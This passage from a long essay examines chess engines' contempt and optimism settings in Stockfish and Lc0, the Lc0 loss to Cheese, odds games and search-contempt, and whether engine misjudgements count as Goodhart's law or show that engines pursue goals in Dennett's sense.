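Five months after the removal, Stockfish adopted a related idea under another name. It multiplied the network's output *N* by a factor *α*, which fell from 1.8 early in the middlegame to 0.9 in pure endgames. Exchanging pieces therefore lowers *α*, which reduces a positive score and makes a negative score less negative, so the engine keeps pieces on when *N* is positive and exchanges them when *N* is negative.

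Nicolet (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20211121-2018*, added a small term called optimism, *o*, before the multiplication:

evaluation = *α* × (*N* + *o*)

Suppose that *N* is −0.05 whether or not White exchanges pieces. Without optimism, the middlegame scores −0.09 and the endgame −0.045, so White exchanges. If *o* is 0.10, the scores become +0.09 and +0.045, so White keeps the pieces. (These numbers are illustrative.) Like contempt, optimism makes an engine with a slightly worse position avoid simplifying.

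Nicolet acknowledged that optimism resembled contempt but named two differences. Optimism had to make Stockfish stronger against its current version, while contempt had only needed not to weaken it. Optimism was also meant to leave the displayed scores unchanged on average. The evidence for a gain was modest. A test of 165,048 fast games failed to prove an improvement. Optimism then passed a test of 121,656 slower games with 30,762 wins and 30,287 losses, a lead of about 1.4 Elo. In May 2022, xoto10 adjusted optimism again to make Stockfish play more aggressively (*Dev Builds » 20220515-1820*).

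The old complaint came back even though the average was unchanged. *Regression analysis of the eval-result relationship*, a 2022 discussion on the code-sharing site GitHub, compared scores with results in Stockfish's test games. When the engine gave itself +200 centipawns, its average result was 0.80. At −200 the result should have been 0.20, but it was only 0.13. Because the two scores did not describe equal and opposite positions, the number still jumped when somebody stepped from one side's move to the other's. The analysis attributed the asymmetry to optimism, although a later test in the same discussion found some even in a version without it.

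This time the developers changed the formula to suit people who use Stockfish for analysis. In *Dev Builds » 20220917-0713*, atumanian (2022) simplified trend and optimism, which made the relation between score and result more symmetric. In 100,000 games each against Stockfish 13, the new version led by 141.66 Elo and the old one by 143.26. atumanian describes this as no measurable loss, which is fair, but only barely, because the difference of 1.6 Elo is about as large as the combined margin of error.

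Optimism was still in the engine in November 2023, when VandeVondele (2023) made its formula symmetric as well, in *Dev Builds » 20231115-1835*. Later code, from before version 19, still passes an optimism value to the evaluation. The contempt option has not returned. Stockfish's *UCI & Commands*, last edited in November 2025, does not list it among the settings, and the release notes for Stockfish 19 do not mention it. In 2021, Nicolet advised anyone who still wanted contempt to download the July 2020 version, the last one the developers had tuned for the handwritten evaluation.

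## What happened when Leela's contempt depended on the opponent's rating?

Stockfish's contempt did not depend on the opponent's strength. Lc0, usually called Leela, was better suited to adjusting for it because its network estimates separate probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. But its developers began by changing the value of a draw, the method Stockfish had tried in 2012.

Leela's developers added a draw score in version 0.24, in March 2020. It let the search avoid draws or aim for them, and it supported Armageddon games, in which a draw counts as a win for Black. The developers later explained that the setting had little effect on the openings the engine chose. Its Armageddon results were also disappointing, because White has very little chance of beating a strong modern engine from the starting position.

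The effect can be weak. Suppose a quiet move gives a 20% chance of a win, 70% of a draw and 10% of a loss, and a sharp move gives 25%, 55% and 20%. Their expected scores are 0.55 and 0.525, so the engine plays the quiet move. If a draw counts as 0.4 points instead of 0.5, the scores become 0.48 and 0.47, and the engine still plays the quiet move. It switches to the sharp move only if a draw is worth less than a third of a point.

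The draw score also leaves the probabilities of winning and losing unchanged, even if the opponent is much weaker. H. G. Muller wrote in the forum thread *Contempt and the ELO model* that an engine that refuses draws gets fewer of them but doesn't play any better. Whether the extra decisive games are wins or losses depends on the difference in rating.

### Recomputing the probabilities

Version 0.30, released in 2023, changes the probabilities themselves. The user enters one side's rating and its lead over the other, and Lc0 converts the network's estimate into one for a game between two such players. The developers call this WDL contempt.

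The conversion starts from the probabilities of a win, *W*, and a loss, *L*:

*a* = ln(1/*L* − 1)

*b* = ln(1/*W* − 1)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and 1/*L* − 1 is the odds against losing. If *L* is 10%, the odds are 9 to 1. These two numbers give an advantage *m* and a spread *s*:

*m* = (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*)

*s* = 2/(*a* + *b*)

We can picture the course of a game as a random number centred on *m*. The player wins if the number is above +1, loses if it is below −1, and draws if it falls in between. A large *s* means the number varies widely, so draws are less likely. When *m* is 1, the probability of a win is 50%, which matches the meaning of +1.00 in Lc0's new score.

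The developers were already using *s* to look for sharp positions, where either side can easily go wrong. The forum thread *WDL and centipawn transition everywhere notes* quotes a March 2023 post from Leela's account that gives the formula. The underlying model is older. In *WDL contempt of Lc0 is inversely proportional to (drawelo)^2*, Ajedrecista noticed that Stockfish's testers had used the same expressions around 2013, and Oliver Roese traced them to a rating program by Rémi Coulom.

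Contempt raises *m* for the stronger player, and it raises it more in sharp positions. According to ChessEngineLab, in *Evaluating Sharpness using LC0's WDL*, an Lc0 developer supplied the formula used for WDL contempt, which squares the spread. On this second-hand account, the rise is *c* × *s*², where *c* depends on the ratings. With *c* set to 1 for illustration, the two moves from the earlier example change as follows:

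| | Quiet move | Sharp move |
|---|---|---|
| Win, draw, loss | 20%, 70%, 10% | 25%, 55%, 20% |
| Expected score | 0.55 | 0.525 |
| *m* | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Rise in *m* (*s*²) | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| *m* with contempt | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| New win, draw, loss | 30%, 64%, 6% | 43%, 47%, 10% |
| New expected score | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The engine now plays the sharp move because the rise is proportional to the square of *s*. If the rise were proportional to *s* itself and still took the quiet move to 0.62, the sharp move would also reach only about 0.62.

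ChessEngineLab calculated this squared spread for several positions. It was 0.31 in an equal middlegame and 0.16 after removing the queens and rooks, so exchanging those pieces would roughly halve the effect of contempt. Stockfish's bonus also shrank as pieces were captured, but by a fixed rule, whereas Lc0's depends on the network's estimate of how drawish the position is. In two other positions, which Stockfish scored at about −0.5, the squared spread was 1.8 and 0.14, so contempt would add about 13 times as much to *m* in the first as in the second.

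Roese thought the formula needlessly complicated, since *W* × *L*/*D*, where *D* is the probability of a draw, ranks positions in the same order. The order is enough for comparing how sharp positions are, but contempt adds the result to *m*, so its size matters too.

The new version also avoided two of the complaints about Stockfish's contempt. In analysis, the user assigns contempt to White or Black, and it stays with that side. Another setting controls whether Lc0 displays the estimate for the stated ratings or an objective score for its chosen line.

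### A loss to Cheese

The developers tried this kind of contempt before version 0.30 appeared, in a Swiss tournament held in January 2023 as part of TCEC's 24th season. Each round of a Swiss tournament pairs engines with similar scores. Chessdom's *TCEC Season 24 kicks off with Lc0 winning the Cup* explains that this format rewards engines that reliably beat weaker ones, which is what contempt is for. Lc0 had just won its first title since Season 17 by beating Stockfish in the final of the season's knockout Cup.

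In the first round Lc0 met Cheese, a far weaker engine from the qualification league. Playing Black, Lc0 gave up a piece and a pawn for nothing, and Cheese won easily. Lc0 won the other game with White, so the match was drawn. Lc0's main rivals, Stockfish and Komodo Dragon, both won their opening matches against strong opponents.

The same thing happened in the second round, when Lc0 dropped points against Drofa. Its play against strong engines was unaffected, and it climbed to third place with 14.5 points out of 22, the same as Komodo Dragon and one behind Stockfish. Chessdom attributes Stockfish's victory to its win over Komodo Dragon and the half-points that Lc0 dropped against Cheese and Drofa. Another half-point from each of those matches would have brought Lc0 level with Stockfish, although Lc0 would then have met different opponents in later rounds.

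In *Cheese*, a forum thread about the game, Engler (2023) offered an explanation but described his knowledge of the feature as "surface level". Cheese was rated 660 points below Lc0, and Lc0 treated the gap as 60% of that, or 396 points. With so much contempt, Lc0 gave Black an 80% chance of winning both at the end of the prepared opening moves and after several unsound sacrifices.

The first of these estimates was reasonable, because the Elo formula gives a player rated 660 points higher an expected score of about 0.98. But the estimate wrongly stayed at 80% after Lc0 had given away pieces, so nothing steered the search away from the sacrifices.

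Engler added that the developers had since limited the gap to 420 points, though they probably couldn't update the engine during the event. The limit presumably applies before the scaling, because Lc0's scaled figure for Cheese, 396, was already below 420. In that case, the limit would have reduced the figure to 252.

The formula for contempt could produce this kind of error. Suppose that Black can play a sound move with a 20% chance of a win, 60% of a draw and 20% of a loss, or an unsound sacrifice with chances of 10%, 20% and 70%. Their expected scores depend on the multiplier *c*:

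| | Sound move | Unsound sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| No contempt | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| *c* = 1 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| *c* = 2 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

The sacrifice lowers *m* from 0 to −2.26. But it also doubles the spread, from 0.72 to 1.48, so contempt adds about four times as much to *m* as it does after the sound move. The engine still plays the sound move with moderate contempt, but with twice as much it plays the sacrifice.

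These numbers are invented, so they show only that the formula can produce the error, not that the error caused Lc0's loss. Lc0 also limits the size of the spread, which reduces the effect. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Releases*, version 0.31 made that limit adjustable.

### Should contempt ever favour giving up material?

Muller replied to Engler that something must be fundamentally wrong with the method. In his view, an engine should always prefer a larger advantage to a smaller one against the same opponent, however weak. Contempt should discourage the engine from simplifying positions it hasn't yet won, so that the opponent has more chances to go wrong, but it should "never encourage blundering away material".

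He also objected to using the rating difference. He said the ratings hardly matter with a king and queen against a lone king, because almost anyone can win. Engler answered that this example was irrelevant because the side with the queen wins regardless of contempt. Lc0 could allow for an opponent's actual strength through a separate setting, the target draw rate, but the developers had to choose one value for all the engines in the tournament.

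Muller did not accept that the queen ending was a special case. He wrote that the result of any won position is certain unless the side with the advantage plays too weakly to win, so the engine should treat giving away pieces as making the result less certain. He also thought the developers should tune contempt for their strongest rival rather than the average opponent, because the best engine would beat the weak ones anyway.

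Muller's rule holds in the formula if the spread is the same after every move, because a higher *m* then always means a higher expected score. The rule can fail when the spread differs between moves. Lc0 needs those differences to favour complicated positions, so the developers could not simply remove them, but they could make the error less likely by limiting the rating gap and the spread.

There is also evidence that a strong player should sometimes give up material against a weaker one. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who writes about chess engines, discussed games in which Leela started without a knight. He observed that the side giving the handicap often has to accept an even worse position to create winning chances, for example by sacrificing a couple of pawns. Keeping up the tension matters much more in such games than playing the best moves.

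This does not contradict Muller if "blundering" means giving up material without causing the opponent any difficulty. But neither a material count nor the score under perfect play can separate a useful sacrifice from a blunder, because the difference depends on how likely this opponent is to go wrong afterwards. Lc0 has to estimate that from the spread and two ratings, and against Cheese it overestimated how much the sacrifices would help.

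### Openings for a weaker opponent

In opening preparation, a misjudged sacrifice costs the user little, because the user can examine the suggestion before playing it. Sadler (2024), in *Getting Leela to analyse and play in the style you want!*, looked for ideas that a player rated about 2700 could use against an imaginary opponent rated 2300. In a common position of the Semi-Slav Defence, the engine suggested advancing the g-pawn two squares on move five:

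1.d4 d5 2.c4 c6 3.Nc3 Nf6 4.Nf3 e6 5.g4

Players hardly ever choose this move. In an earlier post, Sadler advised against testing such ideas with Stockfish or Komodo, because they would immediately head for a worse but defensible endgame. He recommended letting Lc0 play the ideas out with the same contempt setting, so that play continued in the style that had produced them. Contempt takes time to affect the choice of move, because it doesn't change the network's policy. Both Sadler and the developers recommend searching at least 10,000 positions.

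The ratings that users entered did not match human ratings. Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* explains that the developers had based the rating model on engine matches, which start from openings where one side is already close to winning, and that rating differences in those matches don't correspond to differences between human players. To simulate a game between players rated 2700 and 2300 in version 0.30, a user had to enter 2750 and 2550, a gap of 200 points instead of 400.

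Sadler had also set a scaling factor of one half, which he thought cancelled out the doubling. But the same contempt has a stronger effect at lower ratings, and the developers calculated that his settings were roughly equivalent to a game between players rated 2300 and 1950. They thought this was probably quite a bit more contempt than he had intended, but that the suggestions were usually justified to some extent, even if they weren't sound at the highest level.

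Lower ratings produced stranger results. One of Sadler's readers reproduced 5.g4 with the rating set to 2700, but at 1800 or 2200, Lc0 began walking White's king towards the middle of the board on move five. Sadler replied that low ratings could be a problem and that he expected the next version to fix some of the issues. Version 0.31 corrected the rating model and allowed ratings as low as 1500. Before that, settings below 2200 had been unreasonable.

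It also fixed the opposite fault, which had given too little contempt to networks that predict many draws. The contempt a user got therefore depended on the network as well as the ratings.

### Playing without a knight or a queen

Contempt had its clearest success in odds games, where the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. The network's ordinary estimates are a poor guide in these games because they assume an equally strong opponent. Against such an opponent, a player who starts without a knight will nearly always lose, so even good moves have very low scores. Recomputing the probabilities for a much weaker opponent raises the scores and separates the moves that make winning difficult from the rest.

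Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023) announced LeelaKnightOdds, a program that starts each game on the chess website Lichess without one of its knights. The program used far more contempt than Lc0 had used against Cheese. That December, Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster and co-developer of Komodo, reported the settings in *Update on "LeelaKnightOdds"* (2023). Contempt was set to 1,000 rating points, which required raising the normal maximum, and Lc0's own rating was set to 3700. The high rating reduced the effect of the contempt, but the setting was still extreme.

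The same setting would hurt Leela in an ordinary game. Kaufman (2023), in *LeelaKnightOdds*, wrote that Leela with "gigantic Contempt" couldn't be expected to play on equal terms with Stockfish from a roughly balanced position. Most of Leela's early losses were to full-strength Stockfish, which users had entered with an extra knight.

Contempt worked less well with larger handicaps. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that play deteriorated quickly as the developers removed more material, especially bishops. The network had trained on ordinary games, and Lc0 played as if the missing bishops were still there, ignoring the pawns they would normally protect.

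The developers therefore trained networks specifically for odds games, so contempt accounts for only part of Leela's later results. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024) describes training on games in which the contempt version had played without a knight against an engine imitating strong humans. A participant in the forum thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* recalls that the programs relied on contempt alone for their first year, and that the new networks then made them much stronger. By December 2024 Leela played at or above the level of a strong grandmaster without a knight. Without a queen, its rating was between 2000 and 2700, depending on how much time the players had.

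Lc0's search caused another difficulty. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured how often it beat a fixed opponent when it started without a queen:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with the usual search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

With the usual search, searching more positions improved the results at first and then made them worse. A longer search finds the opponent's best replies more reliably, so it increasingly favors moves suited to an opponent who makes no mistakes. WDL contempt adjusts the estimates at the end of each line, but the search still looks for the best reply at each of the opponent's turns. The developers had to limit the engine to about 800 positions per move when it played without a queen, and 20,000 when it played without a knight.

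Joshi's method, search-contempt, limits only the search for the opponent's moves. Once the search has visited one of the opponent's positions a set number of times, it stops revising how often it tries each reply. If by then it has tried the best reply 60 times, another 30 times and a blunder 10 times, it keeps trying them in those proportions, even if it later finds strong evidence that the blunder loses. It searches the engine's own moves as usual. The engine can then use more computing time without assuming a stronger opponent. According to Joshi, the method gained Leela's odds programs about 150 Elo against people online.

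Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess queen for knight double knight odds* (2026) covers games in which Leela gives up its queen and the opponent gives up only a knight. Leela often played for a closed position, where the opponent couldn't easily see how to win without returning some material. People who won usually needed more than 70 moves, and many who were still a piece ahead failed to win the endgame. The report estimates Leela's strength with this handicap at about 2800 in Lichess blitz (a few minutes per player). At that speed the strongest grandmasters can beat it but typical ones can't, and the report predicts noticeably worse results for Leela with every minute added to the clock.

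## Are these failures cases of Goodhart's law?

Goodhart's law applies only when optimising a measure breaks its link to the goal, so an inaccurate measure alone is not enough. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break this link.

| Kind | How the measure and the goal come apart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high measure also means choosing a lucky error | Picking basketball players by height alone |
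| Extremal | The choice leads into conditions where the usual relationship fails | A wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit |
| Causal | Acting on the system changes the relationship | Windmills so close together that they slow the wind |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the measure | People who breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), and the others come from Manheim and Garrabrant, who add that the kinds often occur together. They give two causes for the extremal kind. The measure may rest on a simplified model that is accurate only in ordinary conditions, or the relationship between the measure and the goal may change beyond some boundary.

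### Why the highest score tends to be too high

Regressional Goodhart can occur in ordinary positions. Suppose ten moves are equally good, and the engine's score for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 pawns. Each score is right on average, but the engine plays the move with the highest score, which is the one with the largest upward error.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this bias in business decisions. When all the options are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. The engine's top score is therefore too high by an average of 0.5 × 1.54 = 0.77 pawns. With 35 moves, the average number in a chess position, it is too high by just over one pawn.

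*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the bias is never toward underestimating the chosen option. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the option with the highest true value. On average, the estimate for that option equals its true value, which is at least as high as the chosen option's true value.

If the moves really are equally good, the inflated score does no harm. Now suppose that White can either force a draw by repetition, which the engine correctly scores at 0.00, or choose one of nine other moves. Each of those is really worth −0.5, and the engine scores it with the same random error as before. Each has a 16% chance of scoring above zero, and the chance that at least one does is 79%, so the engine usually gives up the draw for a worse move. The evaluation is equally accurate whether there is one alternative or nine,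 but with nine it has more chances to score a worse move above the draw.

Real positions include both situations. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* used Stockfish 13 to measure how many of the moves other than the best one change which side is ahead. In 40–50% of the sampled positions, more than nine out of ten did. Later in the game, most positions fell into two groups, one in which almost every alternative changed the leader and another in which almost none did. (The measurement counted any positive score as a win and any negative one as a loss, so it ignored draws.)

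The figure of 0.77 pawns is probably too large for real chess, because the errors aren't independent. If the evaluation overrates White's bishop, it will do so after nearly every move that keeps the bishop, and an error shared by all the moves doesn't affect the choice between them. Smith and Winkler likewise found that positive correlation between errors reduces the bias.

Looking ahead changes the calculation again, because the opponent's replies select errors in the opposite direction. The minimum picks the reply with the lowest score, which tends to be one that the evaluation has underrated from the engine's side. Suppose that every position has ten equally good moves and that the same independent errors apply to the positions at the end of the search:

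| Plies searched | Average error in the top score |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.77 |
| 2 | −0.35 |
| 3 | +0.56 |

After two plies, the minimum has lowered every move's score by 0.77 on average, and the final maximum recovers only part of that. The sign of the bias depends on which side moves last before the evaluation. Because all the engine's moves share most of this bias, it largely cancels when the engine compares them. It still matters when the engine compares an estimate with an exact draw score or with a line searched to a different depth.

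Random variation behaves differently from bias. Luštrek, Gams and Bratko explain in *Zakaj preiskovati globlje?* ("Why search deeper?") that the maximum or minimum over neighbouring positions has a smaller error than the individual positions' values. In their example, taking one maximum or minimum reduces the standard deviation from 0.5 pawns to about 0.3. *Learning to Play* (2026) says that minimax tends to enlarge errors, but that deeper searches seldom play worse in practice. Both can happen, since errors shrink in Luštrek, Gams and Bratko's example but multiplied in the earlier model where each position was either won or lost and only one move won.

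### Harmless errors and harmful ones

One objection is that every imperfect estimate would then count as a case of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that every inexact measure is subject to the regressional kind. If that were enough, the label would apply to every move an engine has played on an estimate, and using it wouldn't help explain fortresses or delaying moves.

Later work by El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separates the errors that matter from those that don't. They treat the measure as the goal plus an error, and ask what happens to the goal as somebody selects a shrinking top fraction by the measure. The Goodhart effect is weak if further selection stops helping the goal, and strong if it harms the goal.

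They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. Normally distributed errors have a light tail, so very large ones practically never occur. If the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, very large ones are rare but not negligible, and among the options that score highest on the measure, a higher score goes with a worse result. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, find a similar difference between light and heavy tails in the training of language models.

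Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign case, in which the correlation among the top options fades but the goal keeps improving. For normally distributed values and independent errors, each extra pawn of score brings on average

Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(error))

pawns of real advantage. If the true values have a standard deviation of 1 pawn and the errors 0.5, that is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The score exaggerates, but a higher score is still better, and the engine should go on playing the move with the highest one.

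Rare but very large errors change this. Suppose White can steer the game towards any of 100 positions. The engine scores 99 of them correctly, with values spread evenly from −1 to +2. The last is a fortress worth 0, which the engine scores at +7.

| White chooses at random from | Average true value |
|---|---|
| All 100 positions | 0.50 |
| The 50 with the highest scores | 1.24 |
| The 10 with the highest scores | 1.69 |
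| The one with the highest score | 0.00 |

Discarding lower-scoring positions helps until only the highest-scoring one is left, which in these failures is the one the engine has misjudged. An engine always narrows the choice this far because it plays the move with the highest score.

Optimising a wrong measure does not always produce this pattern. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023), programs optimised an incorrect reward in many small artificial environments. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

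We can therefore answer the objection by optimising the same evaluation harder and checking whether the result gets worse or only fails to improve. The failure is a Goodhart failure in the strong sense only if the result gets worse.

An engine can optimise harder by comparing more moves or by searching deeper. Comparing more moves is a clean way to apply the test, but deeper search is harder to interpret because it replaces the backed-up scores with different and usually better ones. In Rybka's rook endgame, deeper search did worse only because it gave all the winning moves the same score, not because Rybka chose moves whose scores were too high.

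### The horizon effect

The negative horizon effect passes the test. In Berliner's example, a program that could move only the trapped bishop would lose it for a pawn, a net loss of 2½ pawns. With the same evaluation and search depth but every legal move available, the program plays delaying moves and loses 5 pawns. The extra options make the result worse because the program chooses lines whose scores leave out the loss.

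In a 2006 post to the Computer Chess Club, Hyatt distinguished the horizon effect from merely failing to search far enough, describing it as something the search "actively 'uses' to hide things that are unpleasant". He recalled a program in an old tournament that could have made an even trade but gave up one pawn after another to keep a piece, and then lost the piece anyway.

The evaluation error differs between lines, and the engine favours the lines where the error is largest. If the loss were hidden in every line, it would not affect the choice of move.

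The errors also depend on how bad the position is, since only a side that is about to lose something can hide a loss. Such dependence matters in one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's models, where large errors occur mostly where the goal is low, and optimising the measure drives the goal to its minimum.

Of the four kinds of Goodhart's law, the extremal fits best, although the chosen score need not be extreme (it was only −1 in Berliner's example). A material count is fairly reliable in lines where all the threats have been carried out and unreliable in lines where one is still pending, and the search moves from the first kind of line to the second. A delaying move also resembles one of Manheim and Garrabrant's causal cases, in which a teacher changes students' grades without teaching them anything. But they reserve the causal kind for interventions, whereas a minimax search selects from a fixed set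 of lines.

Berliner's examples of the positive horizon effect include two different kinds of failure. In one, the program exchanges pieces to place a knight on a square that it cannot hold, and it chooses this line because the score is too high. In another, it wins a knight for a pawn but misses a better plan. The score measures that gain correctly, but the program has not searched far enough to find the better plan.

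### Fortresses

When the starting position is already a fortress, the engine's error is simply a misjudgement of that position. In the Penrose position, the score was wrong before the engine compared any moves, so choosing moves by their score did not cause the error.

Petrosian's position with the offered queen is different. If capturing the queen were illegal, an engine playing White would still have a winning position. When the capture was legal, engines chose it because they scored it almost seven pawns too high, and White was no longer winning. This is a Goodhart failure because adding an option made the result worse under the same evaluation.

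The fortress is also a clear example of the extremal kind. The material count is a simplified model that fails when locked pawns shut the queen out. *Embedded Agency* compares the regressional kind to interpolation and the extremal kind to extrapolation, and notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because it involves a sharp change in behaviour. The failure was hard to anticipate here because the engines' scores for the blocked position looked like those for an ordinary winning advantage.

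An engine can also lose half a point by avoiding a fortress. In Rudolph's study, the only drawing line gives up both bishops, and engines reject it because they underrate the final position. Their score for the move they play instead is roughly right, since that move does lose for White. Selecting moves less strictly by score would hardly help, because a program that picked moves at random would almost never find the sacrifices. The fortress's false score loses the engine half a point, but optimising harder for the score fails to help rather than making the result worse.

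The same distinction makes some real games hard to classify. In the tournament game that Monroe and Chalmers describe, Lc0 built a fortress from a lost position, and Stockfish's score was clearly wrong. Whether this was a Goodhart failure depends on whether Stockfish had earlier rejected a winning line because the fortress scored higher, and we can't tell from their account.

### Opponents who exploit the score

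A failure is an adversarial case of Goodhart's law only if someone knows how the engine scores positions and chooses moves to influence what it plays. Having an opponent with the opposite goal is not enough, because minimax already assumes an opponent who picks the replies that score worst for the engine.

Friedel moved his king away from a knight he could have captured, which was a good move only because of how it would affect the computer's search. Manheim and Garrabrant explain that an adversary can work by creating one of the other kinds of failure. Friedel's trick fits that description because it provoked a horizon error.

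Whether a failure is adversarial therefore depends on how the position came about. If an engine takes a queen and the capture leads to a fortress that no one intended, the failure is extremal. If the opponent offered the queen because engines overrate material, the failure is also adversarial.

### Contempt

With contempt, the developers deliberately changed how Stockfish scored positions, and it did better against a weaker opponent. This is almost the reverse of Goodhart's law, because the less accurate score was a better proxy for the results of those matches.

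Too much contempt made Stockfish weaker against equally strong opponents, but that alone is not a Goodhart failure either. Raising contempt from 20 to 25 replaces one measure with another, and the new one may be worse. The test for Goodhart's law is what happens when an engine keeps one measure and optimises it harder.

Lc0's loss to Cheese is closer to a case of Goodhart's law. The search probably chose the unsound sacrifices because the contempt formula overrated them at such a large rating gap. This looks like extremal Goodhart, in which a model is used outside the range where it fits. More search may well have made the play worse, since contempt takes effect only as the search proceeds, but no one seems to have published a test of the same position with different amounts of search.

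In Joshi's results for Lc0 playing without its queen, the engine won less often with the usual method when it searched 20,000 positions per move than when it searched 800. A longer search also changes the backed-up scores, so this is a less clean test than adding moves.

Leela's developers dealt with this by limiting the search. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this remedy, which it calls Goldilocks' law. A program with limited capability can benefit from optimising an imperfect measure, but a sufficiently capable program that optimises it can do worse than one that ignores it.

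## Which goal do the failures show an engine to be pursuing?

People who play against a chess engine usually say it wants to win. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) explains what such a statement means by describing three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, an observer traces the electrical signals through the machine, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the design stance, the observer follows the program's instructions and assumes every part works as intended. From the intentional stance, the observer ascribes goals and information to the computer and works out which move would be most rational given both.

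Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was to ask what a rational player would do. He claims only that ascribing beliefs and desires to the computer helps to predict its moves, which doesn't commit the opponent to thinking it really has them. Choosing a stance is a practical decision, and the same person can take the intentional stance to play against the machine, the design stance to improve it and the physical stance to repair it.

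Someone who takes the intentional stance assumes that the system's design is optimal, and so cannot predict what Dennett calls "design weaknesses and lapses". When a prediction fails, he writes, people first revise their view of what the system knows or how it weighs its goals, and doubt its rationality only later. Someone who watches a computer give away one pawn after another would therefore first suppose that it has overlooked something.

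Friedel's game against the CC Sensory 9 shows that the design stance can work with very little information. No rational opponent would give up a pawn to save a knight that White has just declined to take. To provoke this move, Friedel only needed to understand how a limited search treats a threatened loss.

### Critics of the chess machine

John Searle, another philosopher, denied that a chess computer has any mental life. In a 1999 review for The New York Review of Books, he discussed Deep Blue, the IBM machine that had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second, and IBM claimed it used about 8,000 factors to score them. Searle writes that the machine simply selected the symbol for the move that led to the highest number, and that the symbols stood for chess moves only because people had given them that meaning. In his view, Kasparov's real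 opponents were the engineers and programmers.

Searle supports this with a thought experiment. A man who doesn't know chess sits in a locked room and receives symbols that mean nothing to him. He looks them up in a rule book and passes other symbols out. If the book is good enough, he wins chess games without understanding chess, so Searle concludes that running a chess program isn't enough to make a computer understand chess. The man doesn't want to checkmate anyone either, since he doesn't know he is playing a game.

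The roboticist Hans Moravec replied in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999* that the argument exposes a gap between some intuitions of traditional philosophy and what newer sciences of mind were finding.

John Haugeland objected to symbol-manipulating programs for a different reason. In the Eurozine interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, he finds their inability to handle perception and skilled action more telling than the explosive growth of their searches. Chess conceals this weakness because the program receives the position as exact data and never has to recognise a piece. Haugeland also connected intelligence with taking responsibility, which an engine doesn't do when it throws away a won game.

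Neither Searle nor Haugeland gives us a reason to expect the engine to play a different move. Searle describes Deep Blue from the design stance, and Dennett would accept that description. Searle and Dennett disagree about what else a machine needs before it has a goal. The engine's failures can show which descriptions predict its moves, but they can't settle that disagreement.

### Four hypotheses

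At least four descriptions are plausible:

- The engine seeks the highest backed-up score.
- It seeks to win but makes mistakes.
- It seeks the best expected score against its actual opponent.
- It has no goal, only a mechanism that turns positions into moves.

They lead to different predictions for three cases from earlier sections. The first is Berliner's trapped bishop, where a pawn push delays the loss. The second is the queen Hazai offered to Petrosian, which leads to a fortress if White takes it. The third is a position where Stockfish is slightly worse but can repeat moves for a draw, considered before and after a user raises contempt from 0 to 20 centipawns.

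| The engine seeks | Trapped bishop | Offered queen | Contempt raised to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest score | Delays the loss | Takes it | Plays on against anyone |
| To win, without errors | Gives up the bishop at once | Declines it | Still repeats moves |
| The best result against this opponent | Delays if this opponent may go wrong | Takes it if this opponent may fail to hold the fortress | Plays on only against a weaker opponent |
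| Nothing | Delays the loss | Takes it | Plays on against anyone |

The engines behaved as the top and bottom rows predict, but this is weaker evidence against the other two than it looks. Anyone who thinks the engine seeks to win can explain the same behaviour by adding a mistaken belief. On this view, the program pushes the pawn because it thinks the bishop will then be safe, and takes the queen because it thinks the resulting position is won. This isn't far-fetched, since Petrosian also took the queen, and he was surely trying to win.

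If we know the search depth and the piece values, we can use the score hypothesis to predict the pawn push before the program plays it. We can predict it from the winning hypothesis only if we already know which mistake the program will make, and the easiest way to find that out is to calculate the scores.

Contempt is harder to explain as a mistaken belief about the position, because the user changes a number while the position stays the same. A defender of the winning hypothesis could say that the user has made the engine value draws less. The engine would then have a slightly different goal for every setting.

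The idea that an engine seeks the best result against its actual opponent does not fit Stockfish, whose default contempt was the same against Stockfish 7 as against an identical copy of itself. It fits Lc0 better, but only if the user enters the right ratings. If the user enters 2300 for an opponent who plays at 2800, Lc0 plays as if it were facing a 2300 player. Dennett allows for such errors, since he counts misinformation as part of the information a system has.

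The score hypothesis and the view that the engine has only a mechanism predict different things when several moves tie for the highest score, as in Rybka's rook endgame. An engine that seeks the highest score could play any of the tied moves. A full description of the mechanism includes the tie-breaking rule, so it predicts the actual move. This description can never predict worse than the score hypothesis, but we would need the whole program to use it.

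### The right move for the wrong reason

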